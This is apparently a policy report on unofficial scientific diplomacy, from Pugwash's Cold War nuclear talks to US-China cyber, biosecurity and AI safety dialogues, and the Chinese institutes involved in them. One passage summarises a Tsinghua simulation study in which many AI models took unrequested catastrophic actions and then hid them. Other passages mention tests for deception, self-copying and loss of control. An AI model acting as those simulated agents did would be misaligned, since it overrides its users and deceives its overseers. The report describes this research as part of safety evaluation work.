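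The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov to Gorky, and the academy had suspended joint seminars in protest. CISAC nevertheless began regular private meetings with a group from the Soviet Academy in 1981. CISAC's members included Wolfgang Panofsky and Richard Garwin, physicists who had advised several presidents, and they could report directly to officials in Washington. In 1988 the committee began a similar series of meetings with Chinese scientists.

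### What historians can and cannot show

Estimates of what these channels achieved differ widely. In his summary of a review of the historical literature funded by his foundation, Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky finds a fairly strong case that Pugwash influenced the 1963 test ban, the 1972 treaty on missile defence and Mikhail Gorbachev's thinking. Christiansen and Simonen (2025) write of the organisation's "modest impact on world politics".

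The evidence allows for both readings. The historian Paul Rubinson points out in *Pugwash literature review* (2019) that the meetings were private and that Pugwash has no central archive. The main study of its influence in Moscow is the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Russian archives and interviews. By 1994 he had found less in the archives than he had hoped, according to an interviewer's notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Twenty-five years later, he remarked that many chapters in Kraft and Sachse's book hardly discuss Pugwash's effect on war and peace.

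### Sealed seismic stations and the 1963 test ban

A country can detect a distant nuclear explosion in the air by its fallout, but an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a distant seismograph. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. Moscow offered three inspections a year in 1960 but withdrew the offer in 1961.

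Several Soviet and American scientists suggested a compromise at the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. Each side would allow automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", on its territory, in sealed containers that would show any tampering. No foreigners would have to live beside them. Better data from inside the country would leave fewer tremors unexplained, so there would be fewer reasons to send inspectors. Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three of the stations in a letter on 19 December, along with two or three inspections a year.

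An idea from an unofficial meeting became part of a superpower's negotiating position in under four months. This is the clearest such case in the history of Pugwash, because the proposal was specific and the dates are close together.

The number of inspections caused more trouble. Khrushchev believed he had met the American terms because, he wrote, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Scientists added to the confusion. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, knew the Soviet participants from Pugwash and had discussed a possible compromise with the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov. Moscow seems to have taken Wiesner's suggestion as a signal from the president. In early 1963 the Americans came down to seven, but Khrushchev would not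 go above three.

In April 1963 Khrushchev complained to Cousins, who was visiting him with Kennedy's knowledge, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept inspections and the Americans had then demanded more. Cousins took the complaint back to Washington, and so one unofficial channel helped to explain a misunderstanding that another had contributed to. Scientists could accurately pass on the design of a seismic station, but a proposed number of inspections was easier to misunderstand because its meaning depended on whether the speaker had the authority to offer it.

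The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, so it required neither black boxes nor inspectors. The Pugwash proposal therefore contributed to the negotiations but not to the treaty's terms. Supporters can argue that it kept the talks going and showed Kennedy that Moscow would accept some verification. According to Karnofsky, participants in the negotiations have credited Pugwash directly.

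The scientists' influence probably explains the Soviet offer of December 1962, but it explains much less about the treaty, for which there are strong rival explanations. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and parents around the world were protesting about fallout in milk. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China and had reason to show that coexistence with the West brought benefits. Most importantly, governments came up with the idea that succeeded, a ban that left out underground tests. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Washington and London had proposed a partial treaty in August 1962, the month before the London conference.

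### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

In the early 1960s, Soviet leaders saw missile defence as harmless, but some American scientists had come to think that it made war more likely. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles and one side builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence is almost useless against a full attack. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 enemy missiles on the ground, the defence may be able to stop the remaining 100. Fearing this, the other side will build more missiles in peacetime, and in a crisis it will be tempted to fire before it loses them.

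Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann made this case at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The Soviet participants were unconvinced. The Americans repeated the argument in Doty's group, where the main Soviet figure was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who had taken over the Soviet Pugwash group that year.

In 1967 the Soviet government was still not persuaded that both sides should limit missile defences. That June President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, explained the case for limits, but Kosygin heatedly rejected it. He said that defensive weapons saved lives and that the two countries should limit offensive ones first. A year later Moscow agreed to discuss both kinds together, and formal talks began in November 1969.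 In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, each side agreed to build no more than two defensive sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the change to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and whom policymakers listen to. In his account, American experts developed the theory of arms control and won over their own government before the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the treaty. He describes the community as a coalition of factions that agreed on some points and had common rivals. On this view, Pugwash and the Doty group carried an American idea to the Soviet Union, and the idea needed political support in Washington before it could have any effect in Moscow.

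Millionshchikov claimed more in a memorandum he drafted to the Academy's leadership in September 1972. He credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the new treaty, the test ban and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The memorandum is valuable as an insider's opinion, but he was also justifying fifteen years of foreign travel to the people who had approved it.

Soviet leaders also had reasons unrelated to Pugwash to change their minds about missile defence. Their own system around Moscow was expensive and worked badly. In September 1967 the United States announced that it would build a missile defence, and in 1969 Nixon's revised version survived in the Senate by one vote. Even a Soviet leader who rejected the scientists' argument against missile defence could have wanted to stop a rival with better electronics from building one. Some Soviet supporters of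 limits also didn't learn the idea at Pugwash. Sakharov's secret weapons work kept him away from such meetings, but in July 1967, weeks after the Glassboro summit, he wrote to the Party leadership and urged it to accept limits on missile defence.

The scientists' best evidence of their influence is that their Soviet colleagues heard the argument years before Soviet leaders accepted it, and that in 1968 those leaders had respected advisers at home who could explain it. The treaty would probably have been possible without Pugwash, given the costs and the American programme. The conversations may have made it easier for Moscow to accept such strict limits, and to see them as good for its own security as well as a concession needed to stop the Americans.

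### Advice on the Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, soon known as the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", to make nuclear missiles obsolete. The Soviet Union could respond by building a similar defence, developing cheaper ways to defeat the American one, or trying to stop it by negotiation.

Two months after the speech, Soviet scientists formed a committee for peace and against nuclear war under Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy. He and Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, knew the American critics of missile defence from CISAC and other meetings. In 1984 Sagdeev and the security scholar Andrei Kokoshin led the committee's study of how to defeat a space-based defence. An attacker could use decoys, put mines in orbit or build rockets that burned out before lasers could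 hit them. Each would cost far less than the defence, so Sagdeev and Kokoshin advised against copying the American programme. Their advice became known as the asymmetric response, and Gorbachev adopted the phrase after he came to power in 1985.

Velikhov's access to Gorbachev is the strongest evidence that the scientists had influence. Gorbachev consulted him personally and let him arrange for American seismologists to install instruments near the main Soviet test site in 1986. Karnofsky, citing Rubinson's review, reports that Gorbachev later told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in forming his views on nuclear weapons. This testimony is unusually direct, but it was also a compliment to Rotblat. Evangelista argues that the Soviet system made such influence possible because, although it was hard for an outsider's idea to reach the leader, few people could stop him from acting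 on one he accepted.

Gorbachev did not simply follow the scientists' advice. In 1985 the Soviet leadership also approved large research programmes that the defence industry wanted, including work on space weapons. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he refused deep cuts in nuclear weapons because Reagan would not confine the American missile defence programme to the laboratory. At a Moscow forum in February 1987, Sakharov, newly back from exile, and the American arms control advocate Jeremy Stone argued that if Gorbachev believed cheap countermeasures would defeat the American system, he had less reason to let it block an agreement. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered to settle the question of medium-range missiles separately, and the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate them that December.

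One rival explanation credits Reagan, whose programme supposedly threatened an arms race that the Soviet economy could not afford. Abrams (2001), in *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book of the same title, treats this as conservative mythology, but Abrams was himself a leader of the international doctors' movement against nuclear war, which the book also covers. Economic weakness mattered, but it cannot explain the Soviet choice alone, because the Soviet Union might still have tried to match the programme, as it had matched others at great cost.

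The Soviet scientists may not have needed the dialogues. American critics published detailed analyses of the programme's weaknesses in 1984, and Soviet engineers had long experience of failed missile defence projects. The private meetings let Velikhov and Sagdeev question the critics and judge how strong the opposition in Washington was. The meetings probably made the two scientists more confident in their advice, but were not its only source.

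### The charge of propaganda

Dodd and other American critics said that Pugwash scientists were dupes who lent respectability to Soviet foreign policy. Soviet files show that Moscow did want to use them this way. In the summer of 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that the growing scientific movement against nuclear tests could support Soviet demands for disarmament. The Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash. It also ordered a meeting in Moscow, and within weeks more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered there. When Topchiev proposed holding a Pugwash conference in Moscow, he told the Party that it would be "politically advantageous for us".

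At the third Pugwash conference, held in Kitzbühel, Austria, in 1958, Topchiev read out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev. Some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates only repeated their government's position. Topchiev claimed to have persuaded them that it instead showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. The Soviet delegates had come with orders to promote Soviet science and to condemn American and British policy in the Middle East.

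Both accounts were partly true, because the delegates needed the propaganda to keep the channel open. Lüscher writes that they had to convince their Western colleagues that they had influence in Moscow, and the Party that the meetings were useful to it. In 1959, for example, Topchiev sent the Party leadership a paper by Szilard that accepted mutual deterrence, a position that contradicted the official Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev's note called the paper a "cynical price list of cities" for destruction, and this criticism made it safe to pass on. He advised against publishing it, since Soviet editors would have to attack it and that would harm relations with Szilard.

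Evangelista found that the Soviet Foreign Ministry at first preferred organisations friendlier to communism than Pugwash, but Khrushchev overruled it after Szilard won him over. The ministry would hardly have preferred those organisations if Pugwash had simply followed Soviet orders.

In 1957 Moscow was asking for a test ban without inspections, and sympathetic statements by famous scientists helped it present that demand as reasonable. Critics can still argue, then, that the conferences gave Soviet policy scientific credibility. But the best-known case is evidence against the charge that the Western scientists were dupes whose advice served Soviet policy. American scientists spent years defending a view on missile defence that the Soviet government rejected, and the 1972 treaty adopted that view.

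## Choosing the subject of US–China talks

Soviet and American scientists made more progress on the design of a sealed seismic station than on the number of inspections, though both were part of the same negotiation. The choice of subject has mattered as much in US–China talks. Before most of the AI dialogues began, experts from the two countries spent years discussing hacking and biological risk, and what they achieved depended heavily on which part of each problem they addressed.

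### The CSIS–CICIR talks on hacking

In 2009, as American complaints about Chinese hacking grew, China proposed unofficial talks on cybersecurity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) led the American side. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank under China's civilian intelligence ministry, supplied the Chinese team. RAND's *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, by American researchers who took part in the talks, counts nine rounds between December 2009 and February 2015, alternating between Washington and Beijing.

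The fourth round, in May 2011, included people from the US departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, and from China's army, foreign ministry and police ministry, according to CSIS. Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue* notes that by 2012 the two institutes had published a joint list of points of agreement and unresolved questions. The teams had discussed limits on online attacks, communication in a crisis and attacks by third parties. But they had no agreement on espionage, according to *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012).

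The Americans most wanted to discuss espionage. They accepted that governments spy on each other, but objected to state hackers stealing business secrets to help their country's companies. The Chinese participants understood the complaint but declined to say whether the distinction was valid. They preferred to talk about China's dependence on American software, the new US Cyber Command, and whether anyone could reliably identify the source of an attack. RAND found that most positions in the ninth round were the same as in the first.

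More meetings would probably not have helped, because China had little reason to want a deal on cybersecurity. One Chinese interviewee told RAND that cybersecurity might be among America's top five concerns with China but was perhaps not in China's top ten. When the researchers asked people in Beijing in 2015 what China would want in exchange for a ban on commercial espionage, almost nobody could name anything specific. China also officially denied the hacking, which made it hard for its experts to negotiate limits on it.

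The unofficial talks outlasted the official ones. The two governments started a cyber working group in 2013, and China withdrew from it in May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies and a trade union. The unofficial teams had paused when the official talks began, and they met again nine months after those talks collapsed.

### Spam as a first step

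The EastWest Institute, a New York organisation that worked to prevent conflict, chose a much easier subject. With the Internet Society of China, it gathered more than thirty experts to work on spam, many of them engineers from companies such as Tencent, China Telecom, Google and AT&T. *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* (Rauscher and Zhou, 2011) presents their two recommendations and 46 voluntary practices. It advises network operators and email providers, for example, to set up a forum for regular cooperation and to remove spam as early in transmission as possible.

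Spam then made up about 90 per cent of all email and carried much of the internet's fraud and malicious software. Both countries suffered from it, and nobody accused either government of sending it. The experts could also debate methods that engineers already used. Some of the Americans were surprised that their Chinese colleagues wanted industry to lead, with the government in a supporting role. The Chinese experts complained that some American anti-spam groups blocked Chinese internet addresses without explaining why, a problem the Americans could help to fix.

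The institute saw spam as a first step towards harder subjects, and a second joint report, on harmful hacking, followed in 2013. *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China*, another EastWest Institute paper, also recommended starting close to the civilian side of cybersecurity. The engineers' cooperation did not visibly ease the dispute over commercial espionage, which worsened over the next three years.

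### The Obama–Xi pledge of 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of business secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. CICIR's participants had refused for six years to discuss the distinction between this kind of theft and other spying. The unofficial talks may have taught Chinese officials what Washington meant by it, but US pressure better explains the timing. In the week before Xi's visit, the press reported that the United States was preparing sanctions over the hacking, and Obama publicly warned of measures that would strain relations.

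In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published figures that seemed to show success. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served its interests. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that intrusions had fallen by 90 per cent in two years, and that security executives and government advisers had told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word. The company had tracked 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Between September 2015 and June 2016 FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

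The decline began in mid-2014, however, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye therefore treated the agreement as one event among several, along with Xi's reorganisation of the army, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. Segal (2016) wrote in *Cyber Week in Review* that the figures did not prove the deal was working. MIT Technology Review reported that some Obama officials credited the 2014 indictments. The indictments and the reorganisation of the army both fit the dates better than the pledge does. The pledge could still have kept the numbers down after 2015, but its effect cannot be separated from the others using these figures.

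They also cannot show how much theft went undetected. FireEye relied largely on what it found in its customers' networks, so it could not distinguish hackers who had stopped from those who had become more careful. It described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated". Its investigators sometimes could not tell whether a theft broke the rule, because some stolen material, such as navigation software, has both military and commercial uses.

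The pledge broke down gradually over about three years. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three men from a Chinese security company with thefts from businesses, some committed after the summit. A year later a senior US National Security Agency official said publicly that China was breaking the agreement. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two more hackers, whom they linked to China's intelligence ministry, with a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Many analysts think that more skilful hackers working for the ministry had replaced the army units, so part of the measured fall would reflect a change of personnel.

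Segal had told The Cipher Brief that the goodwill would disappear without a visible fall in espionage and some successful joint investigations. Instead, the two countries were soon in a trade war, and their official cyber dialogue stopped meeting. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls the pledge unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge.

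### Hacking and nuclear command systems

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint study of a narrower military question in 2021. They asked what could happen if one country's hackers entered the networks the other's leaders use to control their nuclear weapons. A government that finds hackers there cannot easily tell whether they are collecting intelligence or preparing to disable the system. In a crisis, it might fire its missiles while it still could. Some of the networks may also carry orders to conventional forces, so hackers preparing for a conventional war might enter nuclear systems by accident.

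Here, as with commercial espionage, each government endangered the other. But China gained from stolen designs, whereas neither country gains from a nuclear war that begins by mistake. The Chinese and American authors could recommend restraint, and high-level review of any such operation, without revealing what either country had already broken into. A government that adopted the advice could not easily prove it had.

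### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a model code of conduct for biologists to the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention. Scholars at Tianjin University had drafted it. From January 2021 they revised it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the US and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. They consulted scientists from more than twenty countries and held two online workshops. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021), the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry both supported the work. The revision took about six months, during a bitter dispute between the two governments over the origins of Covid-19.

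The ten Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are voluntary principles for scientists and their institutions on matters such as training, supervising research and taking care when publishing results that someone could misuse. They do not require anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors or explain a past accident, so the drafters could finish them without discussing where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from.

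The signatories of the InterAcademy Partnership's *Certificate of Endorsement* (7 July 2021) include Depei Liu, a Chinese medical scientist, and two Americans, Cherry Murray and Margaret Hamburg. China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the guidelines to the Secretary-General on his government's instructions, and his *Letter dated 23 September 2021* credited Johns Hopkins alongside Tianjin. A Chinese diplomat later presented the guidelines in Geneva, and Wang, in the South China Morning Post, described them as an initiative by a country seeking a bigger role in biosecurity governance.

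The InterAcademy Partnership also publicly called on the treaty's members to endorse the guidelines, but their review conference at the end of 2022 did not do so. Institutions can use the text to write or improve their own codes, but they do not have to report doing so, and it is hard to know how many laboratories work differently because of it. The guidelines have been most clearly useful in diplomacy. China gained a respectable international text named after one of its cities, and the American participants gained principles that they had helped to write and that Beijing was now promoting.

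### Which AI topics experts think could work

Concordia AI now counts twelve unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. For an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, written just before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled one group that had taken part in official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and another that was taking part in track two work on AI safety. Respondents scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would lead to real progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

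The former negotiators and the track two participants both thought cooperation valuable. The former negotiators rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which the two governments already had an agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The track two participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

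The negotiators' doubts deserve more weight on feasibility because the negotiators have watched official talks fail. Kimmel cites the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023, when the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line set up for such moments and the Chinese military did not connect him. The track two participants know the AI risks better, but they probably began with more faith in dialogue, since they give up their time for it. Kimmel also chose the respondents, so their scores may not represent the views of experts in general.

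Four topics did best when he combined feasibility and value:

- the use of AI models to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

### Overlap in policy documents

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between the US and China in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they collected in April 2024. The documents included laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion.

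| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable performance | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, scholars and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Tests and simulated attacks; outside audits; registration of models; labels on AI-generated content |
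| Weak | Privacy | Formal risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs such as chips and data; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries can use the same heading for different concerns. Both countries' documents mention AI and chemical weapons, but a Chinese testing body placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography, and checked for forbidden output. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was concerned with how much a model would help someone make a weapon, beyond what the person could already find on the internet, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

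The American half of the comparison is also partly out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them in Biden's order, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect some continuity, such as in restricting China's access to chips, but that does not help in finding common ground.

One proposal divides the subjects among different groups. Governments should discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and keep them from non-state actors, and standards bodies should handle the reliability of commercial products. Companies could work on labelling AI-generated content. Track two groups would take newer ideas, such as rules triggered by the computing power used to train a model, or AI tools that help test other AI systems.

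Siddiqui and colleagues warn that dialogue is not always most valuable on the topics where there is common ground. The strongest overlaps they found, on reliability and on what users should know, are not in Kimmel's top four. Dangerous capabilities, on which the documents agree only in part, are near the top of his list.

### What makes a subject workable

A subject is easier to discuss when the danger comes from someone other than the two governments, as with spammers and terrorists, who threaten both. Nuclear accidents are a partial exception, because the governments' own weapons create the danger, but neither government wants an accident. Commercial espionage was a harder subject because the danger did not come from an outsider. This also helps explain why chips are a poor subject for safety talks, since measures that protect one government harm the other.

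Talks are also easier when the subject requires little disclosure. The anti-spam engineers could compare practices that were already in use, and the Tianjin drafters wrote rules for their own profession without inspecting one another. An AI dialogue can require much more disclosure. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official, argued for talks partly because they show Washington China's weaknesses and how the US might exploit them. A Chinese participant who reads that has a good reason to say little. Talks on open-source software, which interested the former negotiators, would face the same difficulty, because attackers can use a security hole until someone repairs it, and each side would have to trust the other to report what it found promptly.

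When talks have a technical subject, participants can test proposals as well as judge each other's sincerity. An engineer can try advice such as "remove spam early", whereas Chinese appeals for mutual trust in the CSIS–CICIR talks left the Americans unsure what to do next. But the participants have to accept the same evidence. Tracing a hacker is also a technical problem, but the Chinese side doubted that anyone could do it, which kept the argument going for years.

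By these criteria, terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons is a strong candidate. Specialists can compare how they test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without sharing the model or the most dangerous questions. Loss of control over AI systems is a harder subject. It would threaten both countries, and much of the problem is technical, but an engineer who explains how a system escaped supervision may also have to explain how the company built it.

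Conveners who choose only easier subjects will tend to avoid the worst disputes. The engineers left out espionage and the biologists left out the origins of Covid-19, and their success on easier subjects did not bring the governments closer on either dispute. A convener can still reasonably begin with an easier subject, but should be able to explain why the talks are worth holding even if they lead to nothing further.

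## Who takes part on the Chinese side

A small group of scientists, former officials and institutes, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, represents China in many of the AI dialogues. Some members can add a famous name to a joint statement, some can test a model, and a few can get a proposal read in a ministry.

### Tsinghua University

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which trains many of the people who later lead Chinese AI start-ups, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory. Xi Jinping publicly praised his scientific work in a 2024 letter. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and he gives the same warnings at home as abroad. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual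 AI event, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

His institutes also do experiments. In March 2025 researchers from both published a study of how AI agents behave in simulated wars and pandemics, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarised. In 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models, many models chose a catastrophic action that nobody had asked for and then tried to hide it. Models that reasoned better were often more dangerous. Simulations are weak evidence of what a system would do in real use, but scientists in other countries can repeat them.

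Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, runs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 a science ministry committee he chaired published ethical norms for AI that called for people always to keep control of it. He has signed several of the International Dialogues' statements and, with Yao, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. He knows which foreign proposals Chinese regulators might adopt and how they would have to word them.

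Fu Ying, who led the Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue, has the closest ties to the foreign ministry. In February 2025 she wrote in the South China Morning Post that the leading AI powers should work together on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She ended by disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner who thinks publishing increasingly powerful models for anyone to download could be catastrophic. Fu accepted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes their faults easier to find. Chinese companies are among the leading makers of open models, so it is unclear whether she was giving her own opinion, defending a national interest, or both.

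Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned and Bengio chaired. Few other Chinese scientists in the dialogues have run a large technology company.

### Testers and standard-setters

Shanghai AI Laboratory builds large models and tests other developers' models. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and AI systems that copy themselves. The two also tested 18 leading models against it, according to Concordia AI's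 *Special Edition* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, a program written by the British government's AI Security Institute. Using the same software helps dialogue because testers can compare results without first arguing about method.

Zhou also chairs a new working group on AI safety at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). In that role, he can propose national standards based on good ideas about testing that he hears at foreign meetings.

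The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry. It tests commercial models and works with companies through an industry alliance. In July 2025 it published tests of 15 models from three companies. Some of the tests found high risks, but CAICT mostly did not say which model had which problem, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its tests.

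Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He is the best-known Chinese voice on AI at the United Nations, where he sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body and told the Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. His institute developed ForesightSafety Bench, a test that covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks. In March 2026 he chaired a meeting of more than fifty experts on a report about frontier AI risks for the World Internet Conference (2026), an international body based in China.

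In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology, describes Shanghai as building the systems for testing models while the Beijing institutes work out which risks to test for and why. A convener would therefore do best to start in Shanghai to compare test results, and in Beijing to develop a shared list of dangers.

### Concordia AI

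Concordia AI has no official authority, and its strength is bringing people together. Its founder, Brian Tse, takes part in the International Dialogues. At its forum in July 2024, it brought Bengio together with Zhang, Zhou and Zeng. A year later it ran a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crises involving advanced AI, with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups, and Fu's and Xue's centres at Tsinghua. Staff member Kwan Yee Ng helped write the first International AI Safety Report and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

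Concordia AI is also the source of much of what English-speaking readers know about AI safety in China. It reports carefully and often points out how little a promise commits its maker to do. But it works in the field it describes, and it has a reason to hope that the field is growing.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that China also attended. The Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It has eight founding members:

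- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- three state-backed laboratories: Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development

The last of these has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industry among members who mostly worry about safety.

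Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the association to a group of policy entrepreneurs, people who use their connections on both sides to get an idea onto a government's agenda. In this account, a few Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic AI risks in the late 2010s. Several of them signed international statements in 2023, and the new British and American institutes made them want one of their own. In June 2024, Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute in a discussion with Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk. A month later, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety.

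Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some set up websites on which they claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and, at the United Nations in September, showed a slide about a similar body. The eventual network included the main contenders, so the government did not have to choose between them.

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews as well as Chinese documents, and people who helped to found an organisation tend to emphasise their own role. However, Singer and colleagues do not credit the scientists alone. They think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Both explanations can be true, since the scientists had a design ready that suited the government's aims, but without its interest they would probably have had only another website.

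CnAISDA now gives foreign governments a point of contact, but it is not yet much of an organisation. In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute began with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. CnAISDA does not test models, though several of its members do. Its website was only in English. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

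The association's legal status is also vague, which suits track two. Fu said that the government had supported its creation, and Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, publicly confirmed this in July 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* describes it as a consortium with no clear sign of being a government office.

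One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is hard for Americans to work with because the United States put it on its Entity List in March 2025, restricting American exports to it. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it is unclear when a technical conversation becomes a restricted transfer. Singapore has worked with the academy on testing models for weaknesses, and the British institute has also approached Chinese organisations.

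### How scientists reach the leadership

Universities are one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. Leading academics advise senior party officials, and university presidents are generally party officials themselves. Xue's work for the State Council is an example. Scientists can also help foreigners reach Chinese leaders. In July 2025 Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and leading voice on the dangers of AI, in a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary. Chen is one of the 24 members of the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body after its seven-member Standing Committee.

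The Politburo also holds study sessions, at which an outside expert may lecture the members. Its April 2025 session was only the second on AI. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The official summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

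Three months later, Zheng said at the World AI Conference that AI was beginning to improve itself and that, once it controlled its own training, it might develop beyond what people could predict or control. He added that countries and companies that rush to deploy AI gain a temporary advantage but weaken human oversight. Concordia AI had found no earlier public statement from him on the subject.

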